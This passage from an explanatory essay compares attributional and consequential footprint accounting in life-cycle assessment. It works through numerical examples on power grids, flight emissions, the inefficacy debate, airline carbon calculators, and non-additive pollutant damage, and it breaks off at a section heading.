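# Marginal and average footprints: attributional and consequential accounting, and the scoring of many AI instances

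## What question does each kind of footprint answer?

Life-cycle assessment (LCA) estimates the environmental burdens of a product or service from raw material to disposal. Companies, consultants and public authorities have used it since about 1990 to design products, label them and write policy. A carbon footprint is essentially an LCA that counts only greenhouse gases. Ekvall (2020) recalls in *Attributional and Consequential Life Cycle Assessment* that, almost from the start, different LCAs could contradict each other. Part of the reason is that people use them to answer two different questions. An attributional assessment estimates what share of the world's burdens belongs to a product, while a consequential assessment estimates how those burdens would change if somebody made it, bought it or gave it up. The two estimates can differ widely wherever many users draw on one system, whether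 they are passengers on an aircraft, households on a power grid or running copies of an AI model in a data centre.

Every LCA begins with a functional unit, a measured amount of service that all the other numbers refer to. Schaubroeck, Schaubroeck and colleagues (2021), in *Attributional & Consequential Life Cycle Assessment*, give the example of white light from a point source at 1,500 lumens for 100 hours. A unit like that lets the analyst compare two lamps that differ in wattage and lifetime, which comparing them one for one would not. The analyst then lists the processes that belong in the study (the mine, the glassworks, the power station, the waste plant), adds up what they take from the environment and release into it, and converts those totals into impacts such as warming.

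This is simple when each process makes one product. If a mill makes only steel, you divide its emissions by its tonnes of steel. But a refinery makes many fuels, and a combined heat-and-power plant sells both electricity and heat from the same fuel. Measuring the plant's emissions can't determine how much belongs to the heat, so the analyst has to choose a rule. Dividing a joint burden among several products or users is called allocation.

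Suppose the plant delivers 2 kWh of heat with every 1 kWh of electricity and emits 750 g of CO2 in doing so. If the analyst splits the emissions by energy, the heat carries 500 g and the electricity 250 g. If electricity sells for twice as much per kWh and the analyst splits them by price, each carries 375 g, although the plant's total emissions are the same. Ekvall points out that a steel mill selling its leftover heat can only use price, because steel and heat share no other useful measure. He also thinks there is a general case for using price, since expected profit is usually the reason for running the plant. The standard objection is that the footprint then changes with the market, though averaging prices over several years removes much of this variation.

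### One grid, two figures

An attributional assessment uses average data, meaning the total burden of a production system divided by its output. If a process makes several products, the assessment divides the burden among them by an allocation rule, as above. A consequential assessment needs data on how the system responds to a particular decision. For a small decision, it uses the marginal effect, which is the change in the total burden when one small unit is added or removed and everything else adjusts.

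An example grid gets 60% of its electricity from hydro, which emits 0 g of CO2 per kWh, and 40% from gas, which emits 500 g per kWh. The dams already use all the water they have, so the gas plants meet any extra demand. In an hour when the grid delivers 1,000 kWh, gas supplies 400 kWh and emits 200 kg of CO2. The average carbon intensity (greenhouse gas emitted per unit of electricity) is therefore 200 g per kWh.

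A household that uses 10 kWh in that hour has an average share of 2 kg. If it had switched everything off, the dams would have run exactly as before and the gas plants would have generated 10 kWh less, saving 5 kg. The marginal figure is therefore 500 g per kWh, two and a half times the average. Both figures are correct, and a better meter would not remove the difference. Only the average shares are additive, meaning that the shares of all users add up to the 200 kg that the grid emitted.

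The marginal figure can also be lower than the average. If the gas plants were running at full capacity and the dams had water to spare, the average would still be 200 g, but the marginal figure would be zero.

The saving per kWh also depends on the size of the change. If users of the original grid together cut 500 kWh, the gas plants shut down completely, saving 200 kg, and the dams produce 100 kWh less, saving nothing. The average saving is 400 g for each kWh cut. This is an incremental effect, the result of a change too large to count as marginal. If users cut all 1,000 kWh, the saving is 200 g per kWh, which is the grid average again. Ekvall likewise says that the consequential figure and the average are identical for a decision-maker who can close or replace a whole production system. Most products are far smaller than that. His example of a study that would need incremental data is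 one of a future fleet of electric cars.

Consequential accounting also treats joint processes differently, because it doesn't have to split a burden between products. If somebody connects a new building to the heat-and-power plant, the plant might have to run harder to supply 2 kWh more heat, emitting another 750 g. It also sells another 1 kWh of electricity, so a gas plant elsewhere on the grid generates 1 kWh less, which saves 500 g. The net effect of the heating is 250 g. Practitioners call this system expansion, because the analyst widens the boundary of the study to include whatever the other product displaces. Unlike an average share of a plant's emissions, the net effect can be negative. If the electricity had displaced coal power at 1,000 g per kWh, the net effect would have been minus 250 g, and heating the building would have lowered total emissions.

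System expansion, though, relies on a guess that the extra product will displace another one in the market. Schaubroeck and colleagues stress that displacement is only one possible outcome. Buyers may instead consume more, in which case there is no displaced production to subtract.

In other cases, the consequential study leaves out the joint process altogether. A steel mill doesn't make more steel because a neighbour wants hot water. If the mill would otherwise have discarded the heat, using it adds none of the mill's emissions, though an attributional study that allocates by price still assigns the neighbour a share of them. If another customer would have used the heat, the consequential study counts the emissions from whatever that customer now burns instead.

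### How the distinction arose

The two types of LCA came out of arguments about input data and allocation. Proposals to separate them go back to a paper by Heintz and Baisnée for a workshop in Leiden in December 1991 and to the doctoral thesis that Bo Weidema, a Danish LCA researcher, finished in 1993. In 1994 Tillman, Ekvall and Baumann concluded in *Choice of system boundaries in life cycle assessment* that the boundaries of a study must suit its purpose, and that processes outside the product's own supply tree often influence the result more than details inside it do.

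For most of the decade the two types had no settled names. Writers called the first "descriptive", "status-quo" or "retrospective" and the second "change-oriented", "effect-oriented" or "prospective". Electricity was the most difficult to account for, because it contributes heavily to the results for most products and analysts had no consistent way to calculate its burdens. In October 2001 about 40 people met for three days to work on the problem. *The International Workshop on Electricity Data for Life Cycle Inventories* (Curran, Mann and Norris, 2005) summarizes the workshop and lists marginal versus average data and the allocation of burdens across co-products among its main topics.

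The current pair of names dates from that workshop. Two years later, in the conference slides *Attributional and consequential LCI modelling*, Ekvall (2003) took his definitions of both terms from the workshop's report. The workshop probably settled the terms more than it invented them, because "attributional" seems to be slightly older. Weidema (2003), in *Market Information in Life Cycle Assessment*, connects the word with work from 1997 and 1998.

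Weidema's report also set out a procedure for the consequential side. Its basic rule is that the data should reflect, as far as possible, the processes that the decision actually affects. To find them, the analyst works out which market the product belongs to and strikes out every supplier that cannot change its output in response to demand. If the market is growing, the supplier that responds will usually be the one that can expand most cheaply over the long term. If it is shrinking fast enough for plants to close, it will be the least economical one still running. On the example grid hydro drops out straight away, because more demand does not bring more water, and gas remains. (How well anyone can do this on a real grid is a separate and harder question.)

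Weidema also had a good argument against averages, which is that one must first decide what to average over. For Switzerland, which trades a lot of electricity with its neighbours, he cites calculations by Ménard and colleagues that put the average at 21 g of CO2 for the country's own production, 48 g if one disregards power that only passes through, 140 g for production plus imports minus exports, and 500 g for the connected continental network. All four are valid averages, but they cover different sets of electricity, and the highest is more than twenty times the lowest.

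A Dutch guideline written at the same time recommended deliberately leaving out market reactions, because an incomplete model of the market might add large uncertainties. The two teams tried to agree and failed. The Swiss numbers show that an analyst who uses averages still has to make judgements, but not that judgements about which power plant will respond are any more reliable, which is what the Dutch team doubted.

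### Why the names do not simply mean "average" and "marginal"

"Attributional" is not generally a synonym for "average", nor "consequential" for "marginal", although people often use them that way and doing so is harmless for the example grid. Schaubroeck and colleagues explain the difference using definitions that the United Nations Environment Programme and SETAC, a scientific society, published in 2011. Under those definitions, attributional and consequential studies differ in how they choose which processes to include.

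An attributional study includes a process if flows of material, energy or services link it to the product. The linked suppliers represent the market average only if the product studied is the market's average product. If a household has a contract with a particular wind farm, Ekvall considers it reasonable to use that wind farm's figures. The household's attributional figure can then be close to zero even if the grid average is 200 g.

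A consequential study includes the processes that a decision changes. The power plants that respond to demand for one more kWh need not be the plants that deliver it. The responding plants may all use a single technology, or they may be the whole current mix if every plant raises its output by the same small percentage. In the second case, the consequential figure equals the grid average, but it still measures the effect of the decision.

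The link between a decision and its effects need not involve any physical flow. A decision to buy fewer cars may lead train manufacturers to build more trains because they expect more passengers, though only information passes between the two. An attributional study would not include those trains. In *System Boundaries and Input Data in Consequential Life Cycle Inventory Analysis*, Ekvall and Weidema describe the consequential model as a model of causal relationships that begin with the decision, so it looks quite different from the familiar chain from mine to waste dump. The decision can be a purchase, but it can also be a decision to replace a machine, discard a product or stop an activity.

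The word "marginal" is confusing because it can mean "resulting from the change" or just "very small". Schaubroeck and colleagues illustrate the difference with a machine that can wash at most 1,000 apples, so that the 1,001st apple requires a second machine. A study of that particular apple counts the whole second machine against it, while a study of the average apple divides the burdens of both machines by 1,001. The analyst has to choose which apple to study as part of the scope, whether the study is attributional or consequential. By 2003, Weidema generally avoided the word because of this confusion. He proposed keeping it for substitutions small enough that an increase and a decrease affect the same process.

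The old labels "retrospective" and "prospective" misled people in a similar way, because either type of assessment can deal with the past or the future. An attributional assessment can estimate the share of burdens that will belong to an electric car driven between 2030 and 2040, given a scenario for the world in those years. A consequential assessment can estimate what a decision made twenty years ago changed.

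Attributional and consequential studies trace events in different directions. If somebody buys a finished car from a showroom, an attributional study of the car goes back to the steel and the assembly line and forward to the scrapyard. A consequential study of the purchase starts when the car is bought. It leaves out the making of that car, which has already happened, and includes any further car that the manufacturer builds because this one sold.

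Weidema argued that even a seemingly descriptive question, such as what car driving contributes to environmental damage today, has no objective answer. Roads, refineries and steelworks also serve everything else, so somebody has to choose a rule for separating out the driving. One can instead ask a consequential question about the past, which is what the world would look like now if we had removed car driving. That question has an answer in principle, though it may be very hard to find. In his view, whoever asks the attributional question must also supply the rule, but he did not claim that the question was meaningless.

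## Does one more passenger change a flight's emissions?

If a flight carries 150 passengers and emits 15 t of CO2, each passenger's average share is 100 kg. Someone deciding whether to stay at home needs the consequential figure instead, which may not be close to 100 kg because the aircraft was going to leave anyway.

If the aircraft leaves anyway, staying at home saves only the fuel needed to carry one passenger and their luggage. Yeo, Nosenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Do the rich pay their fair share?*, estimated that amount for four common airliners. They collected fuel figures for 47 routes with the cabin empty, half full and full, and fitted a straight line to the results. For an Airbus A320-200 on a trip of about 630 nautical miles, the line gives 13,246 kg of CO2 with no passengers, plus 15.3 kg for each passenger with luggage. With 150 passengers, the total is about 15.5 t, so the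 example flight is realistic. On a trip of about 3,000 nautical miles, the same aircraft emits 41.5 t with no passengers, plus 55 kg for each passenger.

The weight-only effect on the example flight is therefore about 15 kg, less than a sixth of the average share. It is the same in business class as in economy, because the heavier seat flies whether or not anyone sits in it. If all 150 passengers used this figure, their footprints would total 2.3 t, leaving the other 12.7 t of the flight's emissions unassigned.

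But airlines do change their timetables. If the airline adds a flight whenever demand on the route grows by another 150 passengers, and nobody knows which booking will trigger it, each passenger has a 1 in 150 chance of causing another 15 t of emissions. The expected effect (the probability multiplied by the size of the effect) is again 100 kg. More precisely, this consists of 15 kg for carrying the passenger's own weight, which is certain whichever aircraft they take, and a 1 in 150 chance of the 12.7 t needed to fly an empty aircraft, an expected 85 kg.

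So the third answer matches the average share, but it describes a different situation, in which nearly every passenger changes the total by about 15 kg and roughly one in 150 changes it by more than 12 t.

### When airlines cannot add flights

In 2008 a reader argued to the economist Tyler Cowen that their own ticket didn't cause any extra flights and just made one aircraft slightly heavier. The reader thought the added revenue might encourage the airline to fly more, but that this effect was very weak. Cowen answered with two models in Marginal Revolution's *The environmental cost of flying*.

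In his first model, capacity follows demand. Each additional passenger has some chance of being the one who causes an airline to add a flight, and on average you are as likely to be that passenger as anyone else. In the second, gates and other airport facilities are scarce and underpriced, so airlines mostly respond to higher demand by raising fares. You get your seat because somebody else finds the new fare too high. On a full aircraft, you then replace another passenger, so your effect on emissions is close to zero, and even the 15 kg for your weight no longer applies.

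Cowen thought that the more airlines cut back on flights, the more likely the first model was to be true, and they were cutting back at the time. He expected the second model to apply mainly on routes into regulated foreign markets, and recommended it to people who feel very guilty.

Most routes probably lie somewhere between the two. Suppose that a route carries 100,000 passengers a year and that 1,000 more people want to fly it at the current fare, which is 1% more demand. The fare rises. Airlines respond by offering more seats, and some of the other passengers respond by staying at home. The supply elasticity is the percentage by which airlines expand capacity when fares rise by 1%, and the demand elasticity is the percentage by which bookings change, which is normally negative. The fare settles when the new seats and the seats that other people give up make enough room for the newcomers.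 The fraction of the newcomers who travel on added capacity is

supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + absolute demand elasticity).

Yeo and colleagues quote a demand elasticity of −1.277 for tourists from America, from a meta-analysis of international tourism. That figure covers trips abroad in general, so it is only a stand-in for seats on one route. If the supply elasticity is 2, a value chosen only for illustration, the factor is 2 ÷ 3.277, or 0.61. The fare rises by about 0.3%, airlines carry 610 more passengers, and 390 people who would have flown do not. Each newcomer therefore adds 61 kg instead of 100 kg.

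A supply elasticity of 0.2, which might describe a crowded airport, gives about 14 kg. Cowen's two models are the extremes, with an unlimited supply response giving the full 100 kg and no response giving zero. The result also depends on how sensitive the other passengers are to price. With the supply elasticity back at 2, the meta-analysis's demand elasticity of −0.783 for African tourists, who are less sensitive to price, gives 72 kg, and its elasticity of −1.420 for Asian tourists gives 58 kg. A full consequential assessment would also count the emissions from whatever the people who gave up their seats do instead, since some of them will drive.

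The answer also depends on the time horizon. In the short run, the timetable and the aircraft are fixed, so a passenger who stays at home mostly leaves an empty seat, and the weight-only figure is about right. In the long run, airlines can drop routes or order aircraft. Yeo and colleagues likewise expect that after a fall in demand, flights will at first continue with emptier cabins, and airlines may later approve fewer of them.

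### Spare seats and the slack objection

The step from "one more flight for every 150 passengers" to "one chance in 150" is familiar from arguments about meat. The philosophers Peter Singer, Alastair Norcross and Shelly Kagan used it against the excuse that one shopper cannot affect the poultry industry. Norcross supposed that the industry responds only when 10,000 people give up chicken, and that it then breeds 250,000 fewer birds a year. Each person who gives up chicken has one chance in 10,000 of triggering that reduction, so the expected saving is 25 birds a year, the same number he assumed the average person eats.

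Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that this step is invalid. In his counterexample, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000, and sells the rest cheaply to a neighbour who burns them in his stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month, 5,000 more than usual. A customer who knows his sales record knows that hers is almost certainly not the 18,001st sale. Her chance of triggering the larger print run is far below one in 5,000, so the expected effect of her purchase is close to zero shirts rather than one.

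Budolfson's cases are meat, electricity and voting, but a similar one is easy to construct for an airline. A daily flight with 180 seats might have carried between 140 and 160 passengers for years, on a route where the airline will add a second flight only if the number passes 175. A passenger who knows this can expect to add 15 kg of emissions from the extra weight and very little else.

His general claim is that real supply chains contain slack at every stage, such as the meat that passes its date in a wholesaler's locker and ends up as dog food. He thinks the amount doesn't matter much as long as we can be sure there is always some slack to absorb one person's choice. He therefore puts the expected effect of a purchase closer to zero than to the average. He says the same of a household that turns off its lights. This is his least convincing example, because generators have to match demand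 from moment to moment and a grid can store little unused electricity.

Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) give the most detailed reply in *Counting Your Chickens*. They accept the T-shirt case but deny that markets are usually like it. They start with large changes in demand, for which there is evidence. One published estimate implies that if people bought a million more chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more. This ratio of 0.76 is the chicken equivalent of the correction factor for flights.

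The effect of a million purchases is the sum of their individual effects. If your purchase does almost nothing, some of the others must do more than the average of 0.76, and you would need a reason to think that yours has an unusually small effect. Isaacs and colleagues point out that a million more chickens in a week comes to fewer than three per American supermarket. It would be strange if three more sales at your shop, or a few at shops far away, turned a useless purchase into an effective one.

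They also give an argument that holds however much slack Budolfson assumes. Production may respond to demand in rare, big jumps, but the buyer doesn't know how close total demand will be to one, and averaging over the possible levels of demand smooths the jumps out. In their example, a buyer expects Americans to eat 9.6 billion chickens in a year, with a standard deviation of 10 million. Each chicken bought then leads to at least 0.68 more chickens in expectation, though they warn against taking the number literally. The argument fails for Richard's customer only because she knows his sales so precisely.

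McMullen and Halteman (2018), in *Against Inefficacy Objections*, ask what a buyer could learn from the existence of slack. If a warehouse has to run low before anybody reorders, the slack is the distance between two thresholds, and Singer's arithmetic applies. If a business always wastes a fixed amount, that waste stays the same whatever anyone buys. Many empty seats are like this second kind of slack. An airline that plans for 150 passengers on a 180-seat aircraft still needs another aircraft for the next 150, and the 100 kg already includes the fuel for flying 30 empty seats.

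They also say that when the price of chicken falls, most farmers absorb the loss and stay in business, but those already close to giving up leave. The aviation equivalent of those farmers would be a route that an airline is already thinking of dropping.

*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) offers a further reply, that the buffer argument proves too much. If it shows that one person needn't bother, it equally gives like-minded people as a group a reason not to bother, so what each of them should do doesn't really conflict with what they should all do. The dispute is still open, however. *Ethical Veganism and Free Riding* calls attempts to show that individual vegans make a difference "unsuccessful or at best inconclusive".

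For flights, the replies look right about a passenger who knows nothing special about the route. Budolfson is also right that the probability need not be one in 150, and neither Isaacs and colleagues nor McMullen and Halteman deny it. Information can raise the probability or lower it. An air traveller may have slightly more information than somebody buying a chicken, since a seat map shows how full one departure is, but that is hard to interpret. A half-empty aircraft may mean that the airline has plenty of room before it needs another flight, or that it is about to abandon the route.

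### How calculators divide a flight

The carbon calculators on booking sites and in company travel reports divide a flight's emissions among its passengers, without estimating how much one more passenger would change emissions.

IATA, the airlines' trade association, developed its recommended method with a group of 20 major airlines. The method converts the fuel burned to CO2, splits the CO2 by weight between the passengers and the cargo in the hold, and applies a weighting for each cabin class. If a tenth of the load on the example flight is cargo, the cargo accounts for 1.5 t and the average passenger's share drops from 100 kg to 90 kg. If the flight instead has no cargo, with 140 passengers in economy and 10 in business class, and each business seat counts double, an economy passenger's share is 93.75 kg and a business passenger's is 187.5 kg. The shares still add up to 15 t.

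The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations aviation agency, has its own calculator. IATA kept some elements of ICAO's method but revised others, including how it allocates fuel by cabin class and by the weight of the equipment aboard. Several large booking sites use a third method, the open-source Travel Impact Model, for the emissions figure they show next to the fare. According to IATA's *FAQ Cargo CO2 Emission Calculations*, different providers often give very different results for the same origin and destination. One possible reason is a difference in which emissions they count. IATA's method counts the CO2 from the flight itself. Users can also add the emissions from producing the fuel or show the warming from effects other than CO2.

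Stijn van Ewijk of University College London and his colleagues proposed allocating emissions by fare instead in *Estimating passenger emissions from airfares supports equitable climate action* (2023). In the university's announcement, *Comparing airfares instead of seat size fairer indicator of passenger carbon emissions* (2023), van Ewijk reasons that revenue determines whether an airline can operate a flight, so a passenger who pays twice as much should be assigned twice the emissions. Seat size is only a rough guide to what people pay, because a late economy booking often costs at least as much as a premium seat.

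Suppose the 150 passengers on the example flight pay $30,000 in total, and the flight's emissions are divided among them by fare, at half a kilogram of CO2 per dollar. A passenger who booked early for $80 is assigned 40 kg, while one in the same row who paid $500 the day before the flight is assigned 250 kg.

Differences between cabins also widen. Yeo and colleagues found that short-haul business fares average 2.72 times economy fares. The table applies that ratio to the flight with 140 economy and 10 business passengers and lists the result alongside those from the other rules.

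| Rule | Economy passenger | Business passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 100 kg | 100 kg |
| Business seat counts double | 94 kg | 188 kg |
| Average fare in each class | 90 kg | 244 kg |
| Weight-only effect | 15 kg | 15 kg |

Van Ewijk's team used a database of US tickets to estimate the spread of fares on a typical flight. They found that passengers' shares of the flight's emissions varied far more when based on fares than when based on seat size and class. When they modelled a carbon tax on each kind of share, the tax based on fares reduced flying more evenly across income groups.

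This rule allocates emissions by price, as with the steel mill's leftover heat, so it is still attributional. Its justification is causal, but only roughly right. The $500 passenger does more than the $80 passenger to keep the route open only if the airline could not have sold the $500 seat to someone else for nearly as much.

Travellers respond to the emissions figures they see. Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, describes a study of US bookings from 2018 to 2022, during which seven flight-comparison sites began to show emissions. Travellers became about 22% more responsive to differences in emissions between itineraries. The researchers add that this does not, on its own, cut aviation emissions in the short run. When somebody switches from one scheduled flight to another, both aircraft still leave, so the immediate saving is the difference between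 the emissions from carrying that passenger's weight on each flight.

An abstract for the 2025 conference of the Canadian Transportation Research Forum, CTRF (2025), compares domestic US routes to the same destination from airports within driving distance of each other, using a physical model of fuel burn and public data on airline operations. Average emissions per passenger were 27–50% higher from small hubs than from large ones, while marginal emissions were 63–105% higher. From medium hubs, average emissions were 18–40% higher than from large ones and marginal emissions were 36–65% higher. Both measures favour the large hub, but the abstract concludes that average figures significantly underestimate the saving from choosing it.

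This conference abstract gives ratios but no kilograms, which matters for that conclusion. Suppose the large-hub flight has an average share of 100 kg. The average measure then puts the saving at 27–50 kg. If the marginal figure for the large hub were also 100 kg, the true saving would be 63–105 kg. But if it were only the 15 kg for weight, the true saving would be 9–16 kg, and the average would have overstated it. In either case the traveller would still have to subtract the emissions of a longer drive.

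### What happens if airlines remove the premium cabins?

Yeo and colleagues estimated fuel burn per passenger while studying whether airlines should eliminate business class and premium economy. They built a typical cabin for each of four aircraft types from the layouts of four airlines, replaced every premium seat with economy seats, and assumed that all the seats would be full. Replacing the premium seats raised the average seat count from 156 to 174 on narrow-body aircraft and from 263 to 345 on wide-body aircraft.

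Emissions per economy passenger fell by about 8% on narrow-body aircraft and by 21–22% on wide-body ones. Emissions per flight hardly changed, falling by 0.3–0.4% on narrow-body aircraft and rising by 1.1–1.4% on wide-body ones. Most of the fuel moves the aircraft itself, which weighs the same either way. On a wide-body, removing the heavy premium seats saved 3,592 kg, but the extra passengers and their bags added 6,181 kg.

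Emissions per flight and over an aircraft's lifetime, which Yeo and colleagues regard as the more complete measure of aviation's effect on the climate, both hold the number of flights fixed. They therefore leave out the saving that people who want to abolish premium cabins expect, which comes from fitting the same passengers on fewer flights. If the same number of people flew and airlines cut flights in proportion, the study's seat counts imply that emissions would fall by about 10% on narrow-body aircraft and 23% on wide-body ones. If airlines kept every flight and filled the new seats with new passengers, emissions would barely change, as Yeo and colleagues say. This is Cowen's question again, but about an incremental change instead of a marginal one.

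The effect on airline revenue makes the outcome harder to predict. Premium passengers are 12% of an airline's customers and bring in over half of its revenue, according to a figure that Yeo and colleagues cite. They calculate that airlines would have to raise economy fares by 24–30% to replace that income on long-haul flights. This would deter some people from flying and could eventually reduce the number of flights. Some of the richest passengers might switch to private jets, which typically burn 10 to 20 times as much fuel per passenger-hour as a commercial flight.

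## Must the shares add up to the total, and can they?

When calculators divide the example flight by seat, cabin class or fare, the shares add up to its full 15 t of CO2, while the weight-only figures add up to 2.3 t. The requirement that all shares add up to the total is called additivity, or the 100% rule. It is part of the 2011 definitions from the United Nations Environment Programme and SETAC, under which attributional LCAs of all final products would add up to the environmental burdens observed worldwide. A final product is one that people consume directly and that isn't used in the life cycle of another product.

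Provost-Savard and Majeau-Bettez (2024), in *Substitution modeling can coherently be used in attributional life cycle assessments*, argue that an attributional assessment makes each final product accountable for a share of all human emissions, which a government might then tax. The assessment must therefore count every emission exactly once. On the example grid, a tax on the marginal 500 g per kWh would charge users for 500 kg of CO2 in an hour when the grid emitted 200 kg.

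The restriction to final products matters because other LCAs overlap. Finnveden, Arvidsson and colleagues (2022), in *Six areas of methodological debate on attributional life cycle assessment*, point out that the same diesel appears in an LCA of the fuel, an LCA of the truck that burns it, and an LCA of the waste service that runs the truck. Adding up every possible LCA would therefore give far more than the world's total burden. They accept that the rule can hold for final products, although these can be hard to identify and most LCAs are of something else. It can also hold for one company that sets the rules for everything it sells.

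Even with the right list of products, the shares don't add up to the total if analysts use different allocation rules. Suppose the heat customer's analyst splits the 750 g from the first section's heat-and-power plant by price and gets 375 g, while the electricity customer's analyst splits it by energy and gets 250 g. Then 125 g of the plant's emissions are assigned to neither customer. If the analysts swap rules, the shares add up to 875 g. If both use the same rule, the shares add up to 750 g whichever rule it is, so checking the sum can reveal that the analysts were inconsistent but not which of them chose the better rule.

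Most LCA models are additive because they are built to be linear, which means twice the product has twice the impact. Schaubroeck and colleagues give a nonlinear example in which impact rises with the square of the number of apples. Five apples would score 25 and two would score 4, for a sum of 29, but a single study of all seven would give 49.

### When marginal effects sum to the total

If a burden is proportional to use, every unit has the same effect and the marginal effects sum to the total. For a burden that follows a power law, there is a simple rule:

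if total burden = a × use^k, then marginal effect × use = k × total burden.

With k = 1, the marginal effects add up to the total. With k = 2, as for the apples, they add up to twice the total, and with k = ½, to half of it.

The flight and the grid don't follow power laws. The flight's marginal effects add up to less than its total, because no single passenger changes the fuel needed to fly the empty aircraft. The grid's marginal effects add up to more than its total, because no single household changes the 600 kWh that the dams supply without emissions.

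The overshoot can be much larger. In *A Systematic Approach to Environmental Priority Strategies in Product Development (EPS)*, Steen (1999) imagined eleven people who each pour a litre of waste water into a container that holds ten litres, so that one litre spills on the floor. Each person's average share of the spill is 1/11 of a litre. But if any one of them had stayed away, nothing would have spilled, so each person's marginal effect is a whole litre. The marginal effects add up to eleven litres, although only one litre spilled.

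The table extends the example to other numbers of people, with all volumes in litres.

| People | Spill | Average share | Spill prevented if one person stays away | Sum of those effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 1 | 0.09 | 1 | 11 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 1 | 20 |
| 110 | 100 | 0.91 | 1 | 110 |

Once the container overflows, the sum exceeds the spill by ten litres, however many people come, because the others would fill the container's ten-litre capacity anyway. With 110 people, this gap is small relative to the spill, so the average share is close to the marginal effect. With exactly ten people, removing one changes nothing, but adding an eleventh would cause a litre to spill, so adding a unit and removing one can have different effects.

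The effects don't add up to the total because each is calculated as if everyone else still pours. If two of the eleven stay away, they prevent one litre between them, though either would have prevented a litre by staying away alone.

Counting the effects in order makes them sum to the total. The first ten people add nothing and the eleventh adds one litre. Heijungs, who quotes the case in *The average versus marginal debate in LCIA* (2020), reports that Steen thought one might argue that the last person bears most of the guilt. But each person's score then depends on their place in the order, and sometimes there is no meaningful order, as when many AI instances overload one server at once. Steen called the two ways of thinking "guilt" and "consequence". He based his method on consequences because he thought there was no scientific way to allocate guilt without relating it to consequences.

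### Averages for damage that levels off

Marginal effects can also add up to less than the total when the early units of pollution do most of the damage. Such cases led to a long dispute about impact assessment, the stage of an LCA that estimates the harm emissions do. In 2011, Huijbregts, Hellweg and Hertwich argued in *Do we need a paradigm shift in life cycle impact assessment?* that toxic pollutants should be scored by their average effect instead of their marginal one. In badly polluted water, the marginal effect is close to zero because there is little left to damage, so a marginal score makes further pollution look almost harmless.

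Heijungs put this into numbers, using a curve for phosphorus in fresh water. Damage here means the fraction of invertebrate species that may disappear, and C is the concentration of phosphorus:

damage = 1 ÷ (1 + 4.07 × C^−1.11).

At a concentration of 10, the damage is 0.76. The marginal factor is the slope of the curve at that point, about 0.02 per unit of concentration. The average factor is 0.76 divided by 10, or about 0.08. Multiplying the average factor by the concentration gives the full damage of 0.76, while the marginal factor gives only 0.20.

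On the same curve, the two factors are equal at a concentration of about 0.5, where roughly 10% of species disappear. Below that concentration, the marginal factor is larger than the average factor by at most 11%.

At the other end, at a concentration of 50, about 95% of the species are gone and the marginal factor has dropped to just over 0.001. A company that used this factor to choose where to discharge its phosphorus would pick the dirtiest lake. Its own discharge would do little extra harm there, but if every company reasoned the same way, the lake would never recover. Average factors reduce this problem but don't remove it. At a concentration of 50 the average factor is 0.019, about eighteen times the marginal one but still a quarter of the average factor at 10.

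Heijungs agreed that averages seem to fit long-term policy goals better. Weidema titled a 2012 comment on the proposal "New paradigm or old distance to target?" Distance-to-target methods score a pollutant by how far its present level is from a policy goal. The comparison is fair because an average factor measures the damage between today's concentration and zero, which amounts to setting a goal of no pollution.

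Neither the marginal nor the average factor accurately predicts the effect of a large clean-up. Suppose a region cuts the concentration from 10 to 2. On the curve, damage falls from 0.76 to 0.35, a reduction of 0.41. The marginal factor predicts a reduction of 0.16, and the average factor predicts 0.61. The right figure for this change is an incremental factor of about 0.05 per unit, and finding it requires calculating the damage before and after.

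Boulay, Benini and Sala worked on non-marginal factors for AWARE, a model that scores water use by local scarcity. Heijungs regards their approach as partly an average one. He takes a simpler rule from a 2020 comment on their work by Forin, Berger and Finkbeiner: marginal factors suit small changes, and larger changes need incremental factors.

Incremental effects don't have to add up to the total either. If two factories are each responsible for 4 of the 8 units in the clean-up, either one acting alone would save 0.12, but both acting together would save 0.41, which is more than the 0.24 their separate savings add up to. An assessment of either factory on its own would leave out most of the benefit of cleaning up both.

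### When several causes share one loss

Heijungs objected to averages mainly because real water contains more than one pollutant. He started from the idea that an average should reproduce the total. A 75 kg adult and a 25 kg child weigh 50 kg on average, because two times 50 kg gives their total weight of 100 kg. Average effect factors should likewise give the total damage when each pollutant's factor is multiplied by its concentration and the results are added up.

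He illustrated the difficulty with a door 100 cm wide and 200 cm high. Heat escapes through the gap around its edge, which is twice the width plus twice the height, or 600 cm. Dividing the whole gap by the width gives 6 cm of gap per centimetre, and dividing it by the height gives 3 cm. These can't both be right, because together they would account for 1,200 cm, twice the actual gap. The width contributes 200 cm of the gap and the height 400 cm, so the correct average for each is 2 cm per centimetre.

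The door's area is its width times its height, or 20,000 cm². No part of that area comes from the width alone. The marginal effects are still clear, since another centimetre of width adds 200 cm² and another centimetre of height adds 100 cm². But multiplying each effect by the corresponding dimension and adding the results gives 40,000 cm², twice the door's area.

Most traditional impact methods add up the separate scores of pollutants. For example, the climate score of 10 kg of CO2 and 2 kg of methane is the sum of their individual scores. In some newer toxicity models, including the one behind the 2011 proposal, the combined score is generally not the sum of the separate scores.

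To show this, Heijungs added a second pollutant, Q, to the phosphorus, P. Q alone, at its background concentration of 5, would remove 63% of the species, and P alone would remove 76%. Together they can't remove 139%, so the model multiplies the fractions that survive. About 24% of species survive P and about 37% survive Q, so 9% survive both, and the damage is 0.91.

Marginal factors still work here. They are about 0.007 for P and 0.01 for Q. For a small rise in both concentrations, they give a new damage of 0.9154, and the true value is 0.9153. P's marginal factor is about a third of what it was without Q, because many of the species that more phosphorus would threaten are already gone.

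The 0.91 has three parts. Removing only P would save 28% of the species, and removing only Q would save 15%. The other 48% would disappear if either pollutant were present, so saving them requires removing both. This is a problem for an additive average, which has to assign that 48% somehow, even though the model gives no basis for assigning it to one pollutant rather than the other.

Heijungs concluded that only ad hoc allocations could make the shares add up to the total, such as giving half of the damage to each pollutant. He thought that might be acceptable in policy discussions but was questionable in an analysis that claims to be scientific. He did not rule out a better answer, and challenged others to produce a clear and unambiguous formula for the two pollutants.

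### Two answers to the challenge

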